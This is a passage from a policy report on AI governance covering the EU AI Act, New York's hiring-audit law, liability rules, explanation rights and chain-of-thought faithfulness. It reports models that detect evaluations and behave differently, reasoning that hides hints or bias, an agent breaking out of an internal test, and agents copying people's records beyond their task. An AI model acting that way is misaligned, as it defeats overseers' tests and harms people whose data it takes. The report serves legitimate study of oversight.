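The EU's AI Act was expanded once before it became law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was modelled on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that system, the maker checks a product against legal requirements, usually using technical standards, and national inspectors can remove unsafe products from the market. This depends on knowing what a product is for, but a large language model has no single purpose, and the proposal had no rules written specifically for such models.

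The member states took up the gap first, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public saw the problem. In late 2021, Slovenia's presidency of the Council drafted a compromise text that mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to clarify that a system would not be covered merely for being general. France, which held the presidency next, proposed covering systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted a version of that idea in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release.

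The European Parliament went further in June 2023, with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. The lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted developers to assess risks and document their models whatever the final use. Civil-society groups, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, pressed for the same thing. They argued that otherwise the small companies at the end of the supply chain would have to answer for faults that only the original developer could find or fix.

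Large American companies resisted early versions of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, as *Time* magazine later reported. The most serious resistance came in November 2023 from France, which had changed its position, together with Germany and Italy. The three governments wanted codes of conduct for models, with no sanctions at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. A compromise in December created the Act's two levels of duties for model providers. The law presumes that the heavier level applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

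The older structure made this addition easier. A bill was already moving through the legislature, so supporters needed only an amendment, not a new law. The text already defined a provider, covered companies outside Europe that sold into the EU, and contained a system of fines. Persuading the Commission to start over in 2023, with the same three governments opposed, would have been much harder.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, noted that the proposal relied on existing national inspectors and planned no single EU agency for AI, although Parliament had called for one in 2017 and 2019. National inspection suited hiring software sold in one country, but it made little sense for 27 countries to examine the same few models, so the Commission created the AI Office in 2024.

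Technical standards remain a problem. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk rules, and that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. By then the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It offers a code of practice for them, but following the code does not give companies the same presumption. The product-safety method requires agreement on what makes a product safe, and there is not yet enough agreement about the most capable models to write a standard.

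### How early choices last

Political scientists use the term "path dependence" for the way an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt. Stix applies it to AI regulators, arguing that new institutions are hard to change once they exist and that governments tend to reach for existing tools when surprised, a point Stix and Maas also made. The Kefauver bill is a good example. Thalidomide caused alarm about drug safety, and Congress responded by passing a bill about effectiveness that was already pending.

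*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor after he had vetoed a bill on frontier models, uses the internet as its main example of early design. Engineers built the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. By the 1970s, researchers were warning about insecure computer systems. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network and lost control of it. Within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. The student was convicted under a new computer-crime law, but the weaknesses remained. As the internet became commercial, many more companies, governments and users came to depend on the existing design, and the chance to secure its foundations was lost.

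The paper concludes that governments should build safety into early designs and that the opportunity to do so may not last. It acknowledges that AI differs from the internet, because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over their release. The internet example also concerns engineering more than law, and a legislature can repeal a statute more easily than the world can replace a protocol. Still, companies and standards bodies are now building their procedures around the AI Act's list of purposes, and each year of that work will make it harder to change the basis of the law.

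Tobacco is a more troubling case for anyone who hopes that weak rules lead to strong ones. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. Manufacturers had lobbied for it in place of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. A weak first rule can block a stronger one if it takes away other governments' power to act.

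### When growth happened

In the drug and AI Act cases, but not the financial case, someone inside government had worked out what was missing and had a text ready, or nearly ready, when the issue drew attention. Officials learned where the 1906 drug law failed by trying to use it, and the absurd charge over the word "elixir" showed what the law failed to cover. An agency that never enforces a narrow law will not discover such gaps.

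The power to stop a product before sale also mattered a great deal. Kelsey could block thalidomide by finding the company's evidence inadequate, without having to prove the drug was dangerous. The financial supervisors would have had to intervene in a profitable business that was already running. The AEC did control licences, but it was under pressure to grant them. This power therefore helps most in an agency whose leaders do not also have to make the industry succeed. That is a difficulty for AI regulation, because nearly every government that regulates AI also hopes to lead in it.

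Regulators always needed outside pressure to grow, but that pressure didn't always come from a disaster. The AEC's critics used courts and public hearings, and the AI Act's chapter on models was largely a response to a popular product. The drug disasters were terrible, but the country could learn from them because Congress was still able to legislate afterwards, and in 1962 most of the harm had happened abroad. Waiting for a similar warning from AI means assuming that the first serious accident will be small enough to learn from.

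Speed is also a problem. The FDA waited 32 years for its first major expansion and another 24 for its second. The AEC kept its double role for 20 years. The EU moved much faster, adding rules for models within three years of the proposal, but AI models now change substantially within months.

We can't estimate from these cases how likely an early AI regulator is to grow into a strong one. They were chosen because they are famous and well documented, and all but one are American. Historians seldom study agencies that stayed small and obscure, or accidents after which nothing changed. Even the FDA's history includes such accidents. In 1937 the commissioner mentioned dinitrophenol, a drug that had gone on the market some years before the elixir and was still killing and blinding people. Those deaths had not led Congress to replace the law.

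## Do duties to document, audit and pay for harm still work?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI governance three conditions for accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens identified. Outsiders must be able to observe what the organisation does (information), a competent body must be able to make the organisation justify itself (debate), and that body must be able to impose consequences if it is not satisfied (judgment).

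In Rost's assessment, the FDA meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI. Makers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can withdraw a device from the market. American courts do worse with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret and has no regular forum where it must answer for errors. Still, COMPAS is simple enough that a statistician could check it if a court forced the developer to disclose the method. These are one researcher's ratings. The FDA's task has also been easier than its record suggests, because none of the roughly 1,250 AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 used generative AI.

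Documentation mainly supplies information. An audit can add some debate, and liability supplies judgment in the form of a bill.

### The AI Act's paper trail

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then estimate and reduce those risks, and test the system against metrics it chose in advance.

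Before sale, the provider must also write a technical file that covers the system's purpose, design, data, test results and arrangements for human oversight. It must keep this file for ten years. The system must log events automatically while it runs, and the provider and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An authority can demand these records and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for neglecting its duties.

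The EU AI Act provides for information, debate and judgment. Its weak point is that the providers of most Annex III systems certify their own compliance, and no outsider has to read the technical documentation before the system goes on sale. If the authority never asks for it, no outsider will find out whether it is adequate. There is no evidence yet of how often authorities will ask, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

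For the lender's old credit-scoring program, the file would be short and would stay accurate for years. The agent is harder to document because it wrote a scoring program and later deleted it. A log of final approvals and refusals would not show how it scored anyone. The Act could require a fuller log, because logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks, and engineers can automatically record every file an agent opens and every program it writes. But six months is a short time to keep such a record, since a job applicant who suspects discrimination may take longer than that to find a lawyer.

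### Auditing hiring software in New York

New York City's audit law for hiring tools, Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023, long enough for researchers to study its effects. It requires employers to have the tools independently audited each year, publish information about the audit, and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

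The audit centres on a simple calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a tool that selects applicants for the next round. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
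|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

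Missing data can also change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio to 0.67. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough detail to calculate the range, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers accept that the worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

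The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor randomly generated scores for fake applicants. Such scores cannot show how a tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring.

Most employers posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for 391 employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a determined job seeker might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

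Nobody outside the companies can know whether the some 95 per cent of these employers that published no audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, and each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have paid for an audit and hidden it. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

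Hiding a bad audit can be a sensible business decision. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city's penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. This incentive may help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of their audits, but each audit contains many ratios, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

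The city did little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarised the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the experts available in the city's technology office.

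Unlike the early FDA, New York's department barely used its law, so outside auditors and academics had to find the gaps. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert to clients, reports that it has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. But this growth came with a new mayor and commissioner, whose other priorities include hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it is difficult to credit the hiring law with much of it.

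### Who pays?

Liability depends less on officials, because the injured person brings the case. The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Under these rules, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if the company was not at fault, according to *Agents IA* (2026) from the French news site ActuIA.

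The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely.

The directive's main limitation is that it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them. The directive would not change that, nor would it help an applicant whom the lender's agent refused because of her ethnicity. The EU's most developed liability rule therefore does not cover most of the harm that credit and hiring systems are likely to cause.

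A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of it. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, which can include discrimination claims where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over their records on high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault led to the AI's harmful output. Victims as well as regulators could then have used the AI Act's technical files. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

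The argument returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right wanted less regulation. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish member who led Parliament's work on postponing the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. That is a poor answer to calls for a liability law, because fines under the Act go to public authorities and victims get no right to compensation.

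*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have drawn attention in Europe to another gap, harm during testing. Product liability applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it does not cover damage done by an agent that breaks out of a developer's internal test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. In the United States, California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how much of this harm existing law already covers.

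### Paperwork that changes nothing

Liability can also encourage ineffective precautions. If judges accept an ethics committee and a completed checklist as proof of diligence, companies will produce both, whether or not they make anyone safer. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented this pattern in American personnel departments after anti-discrimination law was passed, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman later found it in privacy. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) call it "symbolic compliance" when a company adopts structures and documents that satisfy the regulator without materially changing its practices or the risks.

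A review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, contains much that is encouraging. Before about 2022, teams often kept no records of how they had tested a system for bias or chosen its data. Later studies describe standard documents, specialist staff and, at some companies, employees whose performance reviews depend partly on the quality of their documentation. Regulation helped, because staff used the threat of it to win money and support from their managers, sometimes before the law had taken effect.

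But more than 120 of the studies report that companies prioritized building and releasing products over this work. Teams had time only for superficial checks, and practitioners worried that the work was just a formality. Some applied all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to defend the model.

This evidence shows more about what staff think of the paperwork than about whether it reduced harm, because two thirds of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Few of the studies looked at generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, though their conclusions are not flattering to the industry.

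The best way to tell real compliance from symbolic compliance is to check whether a document ever changed a decision. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. An inspector could ask a provider for the last three releases it delayed because of its risk assessment. A company with excellent documentation and no such releases may have been lucky, but it would need to explain why its assessments had never delayed one.

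### What changes with stronger systems

The lender's agent runs on one company's model inside another company's product, follows the lender's instructions and exchanges files with other agents. Each company can see only part of what happened. Deng and colleagues describe the same problem across generative AI. The model's developer may have no access to data from real use, while the company that builds the application knows little about how the model was designed. One study they reviewed uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which nobody can see. New York faced a simple version of this problem. The city put the duty on employers because it had no authority over software vendors elsewhere, but the vendors held the data and code that auditors needed.

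The Product Liability Directive handles divided responsibility fairly well, because a victim can claim against the company whose brand is on the product or the maker of a defective component, and leave them to share the cost. The AI Act's separate duties for providers and deployers may work less well, because every company could complete its own documentation correctly without anyone assessing the combined system.

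Harm also becomes harder to trace. A rejected job applicant knows which employer turned her down, but a company whose customer records an agent has copied may not know that an agent did it, let alone whose. Courts can ease the burden of proof only after the victim has found someone to sue. Logs would help if they recorded which agent acted, for whom and on which model, and if outsiders could match them to the damage. The Act does not require such logs for agents that do only unlisted work.

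Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth €1 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €10 million, and if money is all it cares about, it will spend no more than that on prevention. Higher fines would not help, because they would come out of the same €1 billion. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. It required reactor operators to carry private insurance and promised up to $500 million of public money on top. This protected victims but also relieved the industry of part of its risk. Compulsory insurance for AI developers would make more money available and give insurers a reason to inspect, but insurers would need some way to estimate the chance of an accident that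 has never happened.

Audits have a different problem, because they depend on a system behaving in use as it did in the test. That is a safe assumption for a hiring tool, which scores an application the same way whoever submits it. Rost points out that recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's internal workings does not solve the problem. Disclosure would have fixed COMPAS, but it may not be enough for these models. Rost offers this as a hypothesis. The strongest systems in the comparison also had the weakest institutions around them, so it is hard to tell whether the systems' capability or the weak institutions caused the trouble.

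Local Law 144 allows artificial tests only when records of real use are insufficient. This rule would help, especially with agents, because a sample of last month's actual work is harder for a model to prepare for than a staged test. Records of real use would not be enough to guard against harms that must never happen, so the most capable models also need evaluation before release.

### What to keep and what to rebuild

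Records are worth keeping however capable a system is, because investigators will need to know what it did even if they cannot follow why. The main change is that agents can alter files, so logs have to be stored where agents cannot access them. A written description of a system's design will be less useful. Practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review already struggled to keep such documents up to date as their models changed.

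Duties on named people carry over well to more capable AI systems because they do not depend on what the technology can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires the companies that sign up to its safety commitments to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, which are roughly supervising how the company handles the risk (oversight), managing it (ownership), advising on it and keeping watch (support and monitoring), and checking the others' work (assurance). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. That requirement helps prevent symbolic compliance, since a risk officer with no budget can do little. It would be stronger if the officer could also stop a release.

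Existing auditors are a more mixed asset, because their investigative skills will stay useful but their clients choose and pay them. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations that had carried out audits under Local Law 144. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Deng and colleagues point out that companies also control the terms when they commission outside tests of frontier models. The conflict of interest will therefore carry over to audits of more capable systems.

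The rules on who must be audited need the most change, and some of the changes are simple. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place. To deal with null compliance, each employer could file a short declaration stating whether it uses a hiring tool and why it thinks the law does or does not apply. The same declaration would work for companies that run AI agents, and a regulator would then at least know whom to question.

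## Can a right to an explanation survive systems that people cannot follow?

Explanation duties inform people affected by a decision so that they can dispute it, while audits and technical files inform officials. More capable AI particularly threatens explanation duties, because an explanation is useful only if somebody can understand it.

### What the law requires

The GDPR gives anyone subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words created a right to an explanation. Shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, thought that opinion had shifted towards yes.

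The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and showed her a score that indicated very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The company provided nothing more, yet Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act.

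Under the judgment, a company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because most people could not use either. The company must give the explanation even when the system is complex. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest automated decisions and cannot do so effectively without knowing the grounds.

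The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally excluded trade secrets from such requests. A company that wants to keep its method secret must now show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This should help build institutional capacity, because someone in those bodies has to read the method. The court in Vienna had to appoint an outside expert. But enforcement was slow. When the case went back to Vienna, more than five years after the 2019 ruling, the woman still had not received her explanation.

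Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right, which the European consumer federation BEUC had campaigned for. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations that let consumers challenge a decision effectively, a standard that Article 86 does not set. The right may have little effect before December 2027, because the high-risk rules for Annex III uses have been delayed until then.

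Both rights apply only when a decision is made about a person. If the lender's agent copies a stranger's records while looking up an applicant's employer, the stranger can ask to see her data, but she can't use either right because no decision was made about her.

### An explanation that fits in one sentence

Suppose the lender's old scoring program considers only an applicant's income and missed payments. It gives two points per €10,000 of income and subtracts three points for each missed payment. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 4.

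An applicant who earns €35,000 and has missed two payments scores (2 × 3.5) − (3 × 2) = 1, so the lender refuses her. She would have scored 4 and passed with only one missed payment (7 − 3) or with an income of €50,000 (10 − 6). The lender can tell her that either change would have got her the loan.

This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the facts would have changed the result. The Court of Justice suggested that a court could accept such information as sufficiently clear. The applicant can use the explanation without knowing the formula. If one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake, she knows that correcting it would get her the loan. An official can check the lender's statement by running the program again with the corrected number of missed payments.

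The applicant does not learn from this explanation whether three points is a fair penalty for a missed payment. If the program used forty facts instead of two, the lender could also choose which changes to mention.

### Why an agent's work has no such summary

Counterfactual explanations can be produced for complex programs as well as simple ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, produced thousands of them for language models. Their automated pipeline finds an unexpected answer, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the numbers that a short piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused the error. Investigations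 like this cost about $1 to $2 each.

A lender that gave a language model one application and received one answer could therefore often tell the applicant what would have changed that answer. The researchers warn that many of their written explanations are probably incomplete, and they treat only the measured effect of each edit as fact.

The lender's agent is much harder to test this way because it worked for days. Suppose it took 2,000 steps before it refused an applicant. To find out which step mattered, an investigator could remove one step at a time and let the agent continue, repeating each test 30 times to allow for chance. That would take 60,000 reruns. If a combination of two steps caused the refusal, there would be almost 2 million pairs to test.

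Some of the difficulty would remain even if investigators could rerun the agent as often as they liked. The agent may have noted in two places that the applicant's employer looked close to bankruptcy. Removing only one of the notes would not change the decision, so testing one step at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The agent may also have rewritten its scoring program on the third day, in which case having one fewer missed payment would have helped an applicant on Monday but not on Thursday. And an investigator cannot repeat the agent's email exchanges with real people, who have already replied.

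*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation. Standard tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction, gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run of an agent. A language model that checked the agent's log against a list of possible faults did better. One fault, losing track of the current state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. These results further support keeping good logs, but the method looks for faulty steps in failed tasks. An agent can complete its task without any such fault and still refuse someone for a bad reason.

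Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examine causes more directly in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. The team, at the Chinese technology company Huawei, labelled the main cause of an agent's action in more than 1,300 runs. In their simplest example, an agent acts unsafely because of misleading text it had read two steps earlier. In longer runs, many steps may separate the cause from the action, and for some unsafe actions the researchers had to record a chain of contributing steps. The two automatic methods they tried performed substantially better on some kinds of cases than on others.

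Under the Court's judgment, complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining a refusal, so a lender that cannot explain its agent's decisions should not let the agent decide freely. It could avoid this difficulty by having the agent collect documents and then apply one fixed, saved scoring rule to every applicant. The right to an explanation would then survive mainly as a limit on how companies may use agents. That limit does little harm while simple rules predict repayment about as well as agents do. If agents became much better at predicting repayment, lenders and some applicants would have to give up better decisions to get explainable ones, and legislators would come under pressure to weaken the right.

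### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations could also help the lender's own staff to notice when a system is wrong. Recent experiments give only limited support for this.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online and asked each to judge from 20 short profiles whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Three quarters of the participants also saw GPT-4o's written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

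The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction. An unplanned analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three smaller experiments, which found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0 per cent right on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, they got 48.8 per cent right, although their confidence had increased. Another experiment, with 100 different people, also found no significant benefit from explanations.

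The results were better for logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly, and divided 80 people into four groups of 20.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Questions they got right | AI errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
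| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the AI's own explanation did better than the AI alone, which is rare in this kind of research. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The difference is probably how easily people can check what they read. They can compare a written argument with a written logic question line by line. Checking is harder with a picture puzzle, and impossible with a student's profile, which does not show whether the student passed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument from Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together because they do not help the person verify the answer. A loan file is like the student's profile because it does not show whether the applicant would have repaid. Even when people can check an answer,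 they may not do so. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, notes that few participants in earlier studies inspected the sources behind an AI's answer.

These experiments used ordinary volunteers, short tasks and, in Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, only 20 people per group. None of them tested refused applicants, who have the most at stake. A refused applicant knows whether she missed two payments and has strong reason to check the explanation. Paid volunteers and tired reviewers have less reason to check, and reviewers' tendency to defer to machines is a problem for human oversight. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against explanations as an internal safeguard than against the applicant's right to one.

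### Does a model's stated reasoning show what drove it?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were reliable, it would be the easiest explanation to provide, because the lender could summarise it and send it to the applicant.

Researchers call a model's chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. One common test plants a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025. When models used a hint, their chains of thought mentioned it in well under 20 per cent of cases, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, improved this at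 first, but the gains soon levelled off. The team concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Other work suggests that faithfulness depends heavily on the task and the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews several studies in which models trained to reason were more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases it can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer.

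*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of 16 frontier models that measured what share of their written reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. The share was 54 per cent on mathematics problems for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is designed to reason at length. A model may not need to reason about an easy question, so an unnecessary step is not always false.

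This is moderately reassuring when an agent has to calculate a household's debts from forty bank statements, because it probably needs the written steps. It is bad news for detecting discrimination, because an applicant's name or postcode can influence a model without any written reasoning. Experiments since 2023 have found models giving plausible reasons for biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias.

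Stated reasoning can also mislead when it is sincere. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models had to work faithfully from a source document. With what the paper calls opposing sources, 65.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. Such reasoning looks responsible, and a reader would need the original instruction to realise that the model had changed its task. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. The lender should therefore keep the agent's instructions with its reasoning, because a reviewer needs both.

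Asking a model about itself afterwards does not avoid these problems. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change in the prompt would have changed their own answers, and the models' predictions improved considerably. But a different model trained on the same data predicted these changes just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model has information about its own workings that an outsider lacks.

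### Where disclosure stops working

If a system's account of itself is unreliable, regulators can demand more information about the system. In the April 2026 study that rated the FDA and COMPAS on accountability, Rost argues that this works for some systems but fails for the most capable ones.

Rost compared six governance arrangements by a standard method in political science, in which the researcher puts identical questions to every case. The questions covered six requirements that Rost drew from political theory:

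- legitimacy, whether the arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people bound by them could accept
- accountability, in Bovens's sense
- corrigibility, whether outsiders can correct or stop the system
- non-domination, whether affected people can effectively contest decisions
- subsidiarity, whether authority lies at the right level of government
- resilience, whether the arrangement would keep working under stress

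Rost rated each of the 36 answers as strong, adequate, strained or failing, and identified what kept each system or arrangement opaque. The table follows Rost's order, from the smallest gap in ability between AI and overseer to the largest. Nuclear inspection is an exception, included because people often propose it as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Main source of opacity | Would disclosure solve it? | Strained or failing, out of 6 |
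|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Too many devices to review closely | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
| International nuclear inspection | AI has no equivalent of counting centrifuges | No | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models detect tests and behave differently | No | 4 |
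| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Companies set, run and judge their own tests | No | 6 |

Wisconsin's Supreme Court reviewed the use of COMPAS in 2016. It could not verify the tool's secret method, so it required written warnings and barred judges from making the score the deciding factor.

The UK institute tests frontier models before release, if the companies agree. Its problem is different, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Rost cites research in which they recognised safety tests with close to 80 per cent accuracy, and argues that whether disclosure can solve a problem depends on whether the system responds strategically to oversight. By this reasoning, a very powerful climate model would remain governable through disclosure, while a much weaker system that reacted to its evaluators might not.

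Rost found that legitimacy and non-domination were under strain in most of the cases, while corrigibility and resilience seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed. Rost suggests this is because people must understand a decision to accept or contest it, but a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. The right to an explanation therefore supports legitimacy and non-domination, though Rost thinks explanation duties may slow their decline without removing its cause.

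The study has serious limits, most of which Rost acknowledges. Rost chose the framework and made all the ratings alone, and directs an institute devoted to governing superintelligence. Six cases are too few to establish a cause or to separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions, and ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit the ratings about as well. Without nuclear inspection and the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which is hardly a trend. Rost also left out the GDPR, judging it not specific enough to AI, so the comparison does not directly test the EU's main right to an explanation. The distinction between hidden information and a system that adapts to its overseers is useful even if the ratings are wrong.

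### Reading a model's internals

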